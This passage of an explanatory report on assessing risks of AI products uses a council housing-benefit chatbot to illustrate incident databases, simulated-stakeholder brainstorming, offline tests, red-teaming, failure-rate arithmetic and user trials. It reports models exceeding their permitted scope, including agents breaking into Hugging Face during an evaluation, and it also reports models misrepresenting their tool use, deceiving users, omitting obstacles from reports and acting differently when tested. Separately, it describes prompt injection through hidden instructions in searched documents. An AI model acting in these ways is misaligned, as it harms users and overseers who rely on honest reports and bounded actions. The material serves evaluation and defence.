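Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they do not. The β values are weights, "similarity" measures how close the two descriptions are in meaning, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology has the largest weight (1.178), and a shared way of interacting with the user has the smallest of the eight (0.489). The tool shows the five highest-scoring incidents, and a language model writes a scenario showing how each failure might happen in the new product.

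Tang and colleagues set the weights using GPT-4o's ratings of the relevance of 50,000 product–incident pairs. They then tested the formula on 50 products that were not in those pairs, comparing it with a simpler method that used only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o was not told which method had produced each incident, and it preferred the formula's choice in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2 per cent). For an email marketing tool, the formula selected a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method selected one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. On 150 products from the following 20 months, the formula's choice was preferred in 85.3 per cent of comparisons.

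GPT-4o described the products, supplied the training ratings and judged the results. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them, so its preferences were not arbitrary. The test shows that the formula picks incidents that look more relevant than those picked by plain text matching, but it did not measure whether reading them helps a team find more of its product's risks.

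The user study does not settle that either. Its 21 participants were graduate students and researchers familiar with AI. Each chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of their plan for assessing its risks, explored the recommended incidents and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. But the study had no control group or independent rating of the plans, and people who have spent another hour on a plan will often think it has improved. The participants' comments are more informative. One participant began with "a gut feeling" and could later use the incident's sources to justify a rating, but found one generated scenario "a little bit disconnected" from the real incident behind it.

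Participants also named things that the eight features left out, such as the country's laws, vulnerable groups and safeguards already in place. Tang and colleagues added 13 features and retrained the formula. GPT-4o then preferred its results to those of the simpler method in 91.4 per cent of comparisons, up from 86.2 per cent. But GPT-4o was now judging by criteria drawn from the participants' comments, so the rise does not reliably measure improvement. The retrained formula also gave country one of the smallest weights, 0.087, compared with 0.839 for the deployment setting. An incident that depended on American benefits law could therefore rank highly for an English council, and someone would have to notice that the law was different.

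Deciding that an incident does not apply can still be useful. If the council concludes that New York's failure could not happen in its own chatbot because a member of staff checks every leaflet, it has found a safeguard it depends on, and can check that someone has been given that job.

### What incident databases leave out

Incidents usually reach a database only after a journalist takes an interest in them. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the public AI Incident Database receives only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and almost all the reports it receives are in English. One prolific contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking for reports on an incident when new articles added nothing, or when they ran out of time. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9 per cent of incidents in AIAAIC came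 from the United States and 6.5 per cent from the United Kingdom. Databases also over-represent large companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. A small supplier with no entries may therefore have had incidents that no database recorded.

Harms that build up slowly are especially likely to be missing from incident databases. Both databases used for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms that can't be traced to a particular moment. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) makes the same point about children who gradually become dependent on a chatbot. Its 1,331 incidents involving children all come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none includes a child's own account.

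The number of entries is also a poor guide to how common a harm is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the number depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems and how often each use causes harm. In the AI Incident Database, they found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their software estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because some entries described one person and others a problem affecting many. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that reports also increase when AI attracts more attention, and that routine failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes ordinary.

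A council can therefore use a database to add risks to its list but not to remove them. New York's chatbot made the news because it misled people about the laws of a very large city, but the press will probably not report the case of a tenant who loses three weeks of benefit because of an old leaflet.

### Generating uses, stakeholders and harms

A language model can suggest harms that no list or database contains. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents an early tool for this. A user describes how an organisation will use an AI system, and the tool generates examples of harm for different stakeholders. Buçinca and colleagues made the search systematic by pairing common kinds of problematic AI behaviour with the people each could affect. For the housing chatbot, pairing "wrong answer" with "landlord" might suggest unpaid rent.

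*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) starts before a technology's uses have been decided. It used a language model to generate uses of facial recognition and assign each a risk level under the European Union's AI Act. The 25 practitioners who tested it were unfamiliar with many of the uses but found them realistic and rated 94.5 per cent of the risk levels as accurate.

As a developer writes instructions for a language model, the tool Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) shows articles about similar cases from the AI Incident Database. It also generates possible uses, stakeholders and harms, which the developer can edit. The researchers first interviewed ten Google employees who built prototypes by writing such instructions. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing them, but none of the six without it did. In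 a later study with 42 people, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool.

### A network of simulated stakeholders

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) criticize these tools for treating the language model as a single expert, because a single expert tends to list plausible but generic risks. They instead have many copies of a model play different stakeholders and exchange ideas in three stages.

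1. The software starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A language model playing each role names others who affect the system or whom it affects. Those roles name more in turn, and the software merges near-duplicates. For the housing chatbot, a tenant might name her landlord, who might name his mortgage lender.
2. The software links each role to the roles it named, then removes weak links and loops. Each role becomes an agent, which proposes risks over several rounds after reading those of the agents that feed into it.
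3. The software ranks the risks by the position of the agents that raised them. One measure, degree centrality, favours agents with many links. Another, betweenness centrality, favours agents that connect otherwise separate groups.

The links can form different shapes. In a hierarchical network, ideas flow from the top down, as in a company, and in a random network, they follow no pattern. In a small-world network, most links join closely related roles, and a few connect distant groups.

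Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a companion chatbot that offers emotional support. They compared it with a single model prompted once and with Plurals, an existing framework in which several agents deliberate without a designed network. Their benchmark was a list of 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had come up with from scratch in workshops. Five outside experts rated the risks on novelty and on five other qualities, including plausibility and severity. The researchers averaged the ratings for those five other qualities into a combined score. They then matched generated risks to the practitioners' risks by meaning and checked the matches by hand.

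| Method | Combined score (out of 5) | Novelty (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model, prompted once | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Plurals | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, only the five starting roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Random network, expanded roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, expanded roles, ranked by degree | 4.05 | 3.18 |
| Small-world network, expanded roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |

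The search for more stakeholders seems to matter more than the shape of the network, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise. With only the five starting roles, the small-world network did about as well as a single model. Expanding the roles raised the small-world network's novelty score by 1.12 points, whereas changing from a random to a small-world network added only 0.26. A team without the software could get some of the benefit by asking each stakeholder on its list who else should be added.

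The novelty scores cover only generated risks that matched one of the practitioners' 244, so a risk that no practitioner had thought of could not raise them. The most novel example, from an agent playing a parent, was that users might come to rely on the chatbot and neglect their social lives. The practitioners' list already included social alienation through over-reliance, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier literature describes the harm. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks, or 44 per cent, matched anything the systems generated, which is a good reason not to replace the practitioners with these systems.

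The second experiment tested whether the generated risks help people think of more risks. Forty frequent chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams first read a report with risks from the practitioners, and six read one with the same number of risks from the network. All the teams then used the Futures Wheel, a method in which people write down the immediate consequences of something, then the consequences of those, and so on for three levels.

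| Average per team | Practitioners' list | Network's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second level | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third level | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All risks | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the network's list named more socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4) and more risks from system failures (3.5 against none). The other teams named slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 against 1.0). With 11 teams and no reported significance tests, one or two teams that named many risks could account for much of the difference. The researchers counted and classified the risks but did not report how plausible they were. They also gave no team a list from a single model, so the experiment does not show whether using a network justified the extra effort.

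The network's list had some of the faults that Zhou and colleagues find in simpler tools. One listed risk was that poor links with existing systems could slow the launch, which is true of almost any software. Two consecutive entries described nearly the same risk, first as responses subtly guiding users' choices and then as algorithmic nudges shaping their decisions. Nair and colleagues had to discard similar entries from the failure modes their models generated.

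### Starting from a list or from nothing

Lists, databases and models all have these gaps, but Zhou and colleagues argue that people who start from nothing use up their attention on obvious risks such as privacy and have little left for indirect ones. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it, because every team began with a list.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams with and without AI help in ten workshops with 54 people. The assisted teams could ask GPT-4.1 for hints, further risks and related incidents. For a companion chatbot, they listed 96 risks, and the unassisted teams listed 80. Outside raters found the assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. For a system that helps allocate donated kidneys, the assisted teams listed 46 risks and the unassisted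 teams 42, with mostly similar ratings. The AI's suggestions were mainly about what the model being assessed might get wrong, while people thought more about long-term effects on society. The tool helped when a team got stuck, but one participant said that under time pressure the group became "less critical of what the tool said".

A starting list can also influence which risks people name. The practitioners' report in Zhou and colleagues' experiment opened with hacks and data breaches, and its readers named more privacy and security risks. The network's report opened with the chatbot missing signs that a user is in danger, and only its readers named failures of the system. This fits Siddique's argument for writing your own list before reading a model's. Zhou and colleagues recommend the opposite order, generating risks before a workshop. Nobody has compared the two orders directly.

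If the council's staff write their own list first, they cover the obvious risks and can then check a taxonomy, a few past incidents and a language model's suggestions for risks they missed. Many participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops preferred this order.

Staff would still have to check each suggestion against what they know of the council. An agent playing a web editor could easily raise the risk that leaflets go out of date, but only staff would know that nobody at this council has the job of replacing them. Zhou and colleagues also warn that simulated stakeholders may be caricatures of the people they represent, and that no organisation should give an auditor or regulator their output in place of evidence from real stakeholders.

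## Testing the system as built

Once the contractor delivers the housing chatbot, the council can test it by asking it questions. Caseworkers who worried during planning that it might give last year's deadline can now check whether it does. Testing can also measure how often a failure happens, which a diagram or a list of past incidents cannot. The measured rate applies only to the kind of questions the testers asked.

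Testers use offline evaluations mainly to check for known risks, and use red-teaming and automated probing to look for failures that nobody has identified yet.

### An offline evaluation of the chatbot

The testers begin by choosing specific statements they can check, such as "When a tenant asks about a deadline, the chatbot gives the current one for her kind of claim." "The chatbot gives good advice" is too vague, because two testers could disagree about whether it had passed. Most of the statements come from the hazard analysis and the lists of known risks, and it makes sense to start with the failures that would hurt people most.

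Next, caseworkers write test questions the way tenants would, with spelling mistakes and missing details, and record the correct answer to each. They should take the answers from the current rules, because answers taken from the leaflets wouldn't reveal that a leaflet is outdated. A few questions should have no answer in the leaflets, to test whether the chatbot responds that it can't answer.

The testers then run the questions through the whole product, with the real document store and the real transfer to the advice line. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so they ask each question several times. They save every answer, the passages the search found and the model version.

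A program can check whether an answer gives the right date, but a caseworker has to judge whether an explanation would mislead someone. When there are thousands of answers, testers often have a second language model mark them from written instructions, then check a sample of its marks against a caseworker's. They also count wrong deadlines separately from wrong opening hours.

Finally, someone should read the answers that failed and some of those that passed, because an offline evaluation can reveal new risks at this step only if the team looks beyond the total score. If the chatbot gets 15 questions wrong and nine of those answers came from one leaflet, the council has found a possible problem with that leaflet that the score alone would not show. An answer that passed might give the right date but also advise the tenant to email her bank details, and the scoring would miss this if nobody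 had thought of that risk.

Tests are more useful if another person can repeat them after the software changes. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) lists what a record of a privacy test should contain. The table applies this list to a failure from the hazard analysis, in which the chatbot repeats one tenant's messages to another.

| What the record contains | In the housing-benefit chatbot |
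| --- | --- |
| The state of the data | Test account A has typed in an invented address |
| Who acts, and with what permission | Test account B, which may not see A's messages |
| The trigger | B asks which address the council has on file |
| Expected behaviour | The chatbot gives B no address |
| How to tell a pass from a failure | A search for the invented address finds it only in A's own records |
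| Severity | 10 out of 10 |
| Versions | The model, its instructions, the search software and the privacy policy |
| Who fixes a failure | The contractor's security engineer |
| What must trigger a repeat | A new model, or any change to how the software stores conversations |

The invented address is what security engineers call a canary, a harmless piece of data that should never appear anywhere else. Using one makes the result easy to judge and puts no real tenant's address at risk.

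### Red-teaming and automated probing

A red-teamer can change approach after every answer, so she can find failures that a fixed set of questions would miss. She might pose as a tenant's landlord and, when the chatbot refuses to discuss the claim, say that she is the tenant's sister and that it is an emergency. While looking for a privacy failure, she may discover that the chatbot will draft a threatening letter about rent arrears.

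An attacker can manipulate the chatbot through the documents it searches, without typing anything to it. If housing associations can add their own leaflets to the document store, someone could hide an instruction in one for the language model to follow whenever the search finds that leaflet. Kota describes a test in which the testers put a harmless instruction in a public document and a canary in a private one, then ask a question likely to bring up both. The system fails if the canary appears in the answer, in a link or in anything the software sends elsewhere. The security firm PromptArmor had shown a similar weakness in Slack AI, an assistant in a workplace messaging product, where text in a public channel could cause the assistant to put a user's private information into a link. Slack issued a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

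Red-teamers still have to decide what counts as a failure. Kota points out that getting an AI agent to produce something strange does not necessarily reveal a privacy problem. Kota instead suggests giving the agent one narrow task, such as summarising a contract in a particular folder, and placing invented records in neighbouring folders. The agent fails if it opens those records without asking for approval, however sensible its summary is.

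Automated probing uses software to do similar work. A program or another language model generates thousands of inputs, checks the responses and varies the inputs that came closest to causing a failure. This method can test far more inputs than a person can, but it requires some way to detect failures, and an unusual failure may go unnoticed until a person reads the output.

Neither method gives a failure rate for ordinary use. If red-teamers break the chatbot in 30 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean it will fail three in ten tenants, because tenants aren't trying to break it. The result shows that the chatbot can fail and how someone could make it fail. The team can then turn each successful attack into a named test and repeat it on every later version.

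Testing can itself cause harm. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the month before. OpenAI later built a test from the incident. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, the test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of trials, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

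Large developers now run many kinds of test on each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, lists fixed sets of attacks and attacks that develop over several messages. It also covers hidden instructions, conversations with simulated users in distress, a broken search tool, and evaluations by two outside organisations. One section covers factual errors in cases that users had flagged, so complaints about earlier models became tests for the new one.

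### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose the chatbot reveals one tenant's messages to another in one conversation in 10,000. Any single test then has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent tests, the chance that all of them pass is:

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, a team has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no leaks in its tests, even though the system would leak messages about 100 times in every million conversations.

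In practice the testers don't know the failure rate, p. They know that all 1,000 tests passed, and they want to know how high p could still be. They usually find the failure rate at which 1,000 straight passes would have a 5 per cent chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound. At that rate, the system would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that.

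A quick way to get the same figure is to divide 3 by the number of tests.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | 300 | 37% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 | 5% |
| 100,000 | About 0.003% | 30 | Less than 0.01% |

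The same arithmetic applies to a reported failure rate of zero. If a company ran a test 100 times and the model never failed, the true rate in that situation could still be as high as 3 per cent.

These figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Caseworkers tend to write clear test questions about one benefit at a time, while a tenant may describe her divorce, her new job and her rent arrears in one long message without asking a clear question. If the chatbot fails mostly on messages like hers, its results on 1,000 clear questions are a poor guide to how often it will fail in real use.

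The tests also have to be independent. Software can turn 50 questions into 30,000 by rewording them, but if all 50 are about tenants who rent from the council, none of the rewordings will show how the chatbot treats private renters. And the scoring has to catch every failure. If the marker notices only half of them, 1,000 tests with no recorded failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3.

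Even when the bound on the overall error rate is low, the bound for a particular topic can be much higher. If only 20 of the 1,000 questions were about deadlines and the chatbot got all 20 right, its error rate on deadlines could still be about 14 per cent. The council could instead ask 1,000 questions about deadlines alone. If the chatbot got them all right, the bound for deadlines would be 0.3 per cent, and if such questions make up 2 per cent of what tenants ask, wrong deadlines would affect at most about 60 conversations in a million. This is a much better use of the caseworkers' time if they already know that deadlines are a danger.

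### Replaying past conversations

The surest way to get realistic questions is to use ones that people have asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. OpenAI takes users' conversations with the current model, uses software to remove identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list, and a language model marks the replies for the kinds that are. The team uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often users will encounter them. After the release, it checks the forecast by measuring the same things in real conversations.

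Replaying real conversations also gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. This matters because models can sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the software after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

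Among problems whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the problem would become more or less common 84 per cent of the time. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. On the problems that both methods covered, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, while the hard prompts did so 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Hard prompts show how a model behaves in difficult cases, but here they were a poor guide to whether ordinary users would see a problem more often.

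Forecasting the exact rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a problem really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, and they were closer for only 11 of the 20 problems. They did better on the 11 problems whose rates changed most, where they were closer for eight. Those problems matter most for a decision about release.

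The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation but presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the software used for the test and the software that ran ChatGPT. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less than the researchers had expected.

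Calculator hacking is also the researchers' best evidence that replaying conversations can reveal an unlisted risk. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that they know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and it detected the behaviour, so they would have been warned in time. The old conversations did not need to contain the problem, because the new model produced it when writing its own replies. This is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers treat it as limited evidence.

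Even a million conversations are too few to reliably catch the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. By the formula above, a million replayed conversations would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI reports that the practical limit for detecting failures in its experiments was about one in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use red-teaming and targeted tests for rarer failures.

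Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. An agent may edit files or send messages hundreds of times, and letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the damage the testers are trying to predict. For a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the result of each action. At first the invented sessions were easy to spot, and a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the invented one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

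Most organisations do not have a million conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to compare models roughly, but it would be little help to a council that wants to know how a model handles questions about housing benefit.

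The council already has the questions that tenants typed into its old search page. It could remove names and addresses, put several thousand of these questions to the new chatbot and have caseworkers read any answer that looks wrong. However, people type only a few words into a search box and may tell a chatbot much more. Questions from November will also include few about rules that change in April. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a problem often varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, and the researchers now think the most recent conversations may be the best to replay.

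A test based on old records will miss people who are not in them. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The council's records would not include tenants who always phoned instead of using the website.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Test results matter only if somebody is willing to act on them. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped the release after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown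 high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions.

The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers and users intend. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls the model's two faults a potentially dangerous combination. An agent that exceeds its instructions is harder to stop if it doesn't report this honestly.

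The case is good evidence that tests can change a company's decision about a product, even one it has already scheduled. It cannot show how much harm the decision prevented because the public never used the model, so unlike with GPT-5.4, there is no rate of real failures to compare with the test results. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it, since the next company might read similar results differently.

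OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary of the tests. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to manipulate into answering dangerous requests, and adjusted which requests the model refuses. As with most releases, the company fixed the faults it could and judged the rest acceptable before releasing the model.

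### What a passed test can miss

A test finds only the failures its scoring can detect. A test that checks only whether the sum is right would miss calculator hacking, because the fault lies in what the model told the user about how it got the answer. Williams and colleagues could detect some kinds of deception because their marker could read the model's written reasoning. They warn that this may stop working if future models leave steps out of their reasoning or learn to hide their intentions. A council that buys access to a model may not be able to see this reasoning.

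Many tests also leave out the product around the model, so a supplier could report perfect results even though the council's software had copied the leaflets only once. To find this fault, the testers would have to change a leaflet, wait overnight and ask the chatbot about it.

Privacy settings need the same testing. Suppose the chatbot has a switch that lets tenants opt out of having their messages used for training. The screen may confirm the choice while a copy of the messages still goes to the contractor every night. Kota recommends creating similar test messages just before and after using the switch, then tracing both through every export and database. Kota cites the US Federal Trade Commission's allegation that Everalbum, a photo storage company, misled people about keeping their pictures after they closed their accounts. The commission's order required Everalbum to delete certain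 models and algorithms as well as the pictures, so testers may also have to check what a company has built from the data.

Ready-made tests are often poorly suited to harms that depend on culture and setting. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluated systems based on language models. The interviews covered representational harm, which occurs when a system stereotypes or demeans a social group or ignores its existence. Researchers have published many datasets and tools for measuring it, but all 12 practitioners had rejected some as not specific enough to their needs, and five had been unable to use any. Many built their own tests from company data instead.

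The practitioners had other reasons for distrust. One had examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of the samples merely mentioned gender. The same person complained that after using such a test "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Half of the practitioners were uncomfortable using public tests because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Harvey and colleagues held the interviews in mid-2024. Few of the people they approached agreed to take part, and half of those who did worked for large technology companies, so the study identifies difficulties without showing how common they are.

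The council could write its own test by sending the chatbot each of 200 questions twice, changing only the tenant's name, and having caseworkers look for differences in tone or advice. This would be more suitable than a public dataset of racial stereotypes, which would probably not show whether the chatbot warns tenants with foreign names about benefit fraud more often than it warns other tenants.

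Some participants in Harvey and colleagues' study often gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no clear way to fix it. This is understandable in a busy team, but it leaves managers unaware of some of the risks they most need to know about. If the council found that its chatbot treated tenants differently depending on their names, and the contractor could not correct this, the council could still decide not to release the chatbot or to stop it from answering questions about fraud.

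## Trials with ordinary users before release

Suppose a tenant asks the housing chatbot how long she has to claim, and it correctly answers that she has one month from the date on her letter. She misreads this, counts from the day she opened the envelope, and applies four days late. A caseworker marking the answer in an offline evaluation would pass it because it is accurate.

The answers people get also depend on what they tell the chatbot. A tenant who doesn't realise that her recent move matters will leave it out, and the chatbot may give her advice that would be correct only if she hadn't moved. The caseworkers' clear test questions would not reveal this problem. Replayed conversations are closer to what people type, but they stop after one new reply, so nobody learns what the person would have done next.

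To find these risks, an organisation has to watch people use the system. Mark Przybocki of NIST, quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, argues that human testers can help reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time".

### Ways to run a trial

| Kind of trial | What the organisation does | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field test | Recruits people and gives them a realistic task, such as finding out when a claim is due | Conversations, answers to questionnaires, and what people do or plan to do next |
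| Controlled trial | Assigns people at random to use the system or to manage without it | The difference in results between the groups |
| Opt-in early access | Lets volunteers use an unfinished version for their own purposes | Usage logs, complaints and questions that nobody planned for |
| Small A/B test | Gives a random few per cent of existing users the new version | Differences in behaviour, such as repeated questions or calls to the advice line |

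A field test would reveal the tenant's mistake if the council asked each tester afterwards on what date she would have to apply. But if a fifth of testers gave the wrong date, the council still wouldn't know whether the chatbot was worse than the leaflets. It could find out by running a controlled trial in which one group uses only the leaflets.

Early access is a good way to find topics the planners never considered, because volunteers use the system on their own problems. But volunteers also tend to like new software and forgive its faults.

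An A/B test needs a product that people already use, such as the council's old search page. The council assigns each tenant a version at random, so it can be fairly confident that a large difference between the groups comes from the software. Detecting rare harms requires many users, though. Suppose 1 per cent of tenants claim late after using the search page, and the chatbot would double that to 2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, the council would need about 2,300 tenants in each group. With 200 in each, it would expect two late claims in the search page group and four in the chatbot group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

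User ratings can miss errors, since tenants may give a high rating to a friendly answer with the wrong date in it. The Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* describes a playbook for development projects that separates whether a tool works as intended, whether it engages users and whether it improves outcomes. An A/B test that records only clicks and ratings measures only engagement. To learn about late claims, the council has to link the test to its claims records, and it should decide beforehand how many late claims would make it stop.

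### A randomised trial of medical advice

The clearest evidence that good test results may not carry over to users comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written scenarios to act out. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

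Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses, with at most two from each person.

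The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

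Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important symptoms. In seven of those 16, the participant gave more information later. When the models suggested conditions, they offered 2.21 on average, of which only 34 per cent were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

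A single missing detail can change the advice a user gets. For example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room, whereas a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

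The fall from about 95 per cent to under 35 per cent somewhat overstates the loss. The researchers accepted an answer if any condition in it was right, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone chose exactly one. That gap was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The comparison with the control group is stronger evidence against the chatbots because both groups answered the same questions under the same rules.

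User satisfaction would have been a poor guide to whether the model helped. Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though the model had not improved their answers.

The researchers collected the data in 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether the people using them would do better. Tests using written cases have continued to find problems in products meant for patients. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies, and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could manage at home. That study did not involve users, so it cannot show whether people would have followed the advice.

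A newer trial used real patients but had no control group. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors at one hospital watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance. They corrected or added to as many as six conversations. By the same arithmetic as for offline tests, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3 per cent. Google's parent company funded the study. Having a doctor ready to step in is a sensible way to begin with real patients, but it means the trial reveals little about what happens when a patient is alone with the chatbot.

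### Benchmarks and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts the result. Bean and colleagues tried two.

The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores bore little relation to how well participants did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent.

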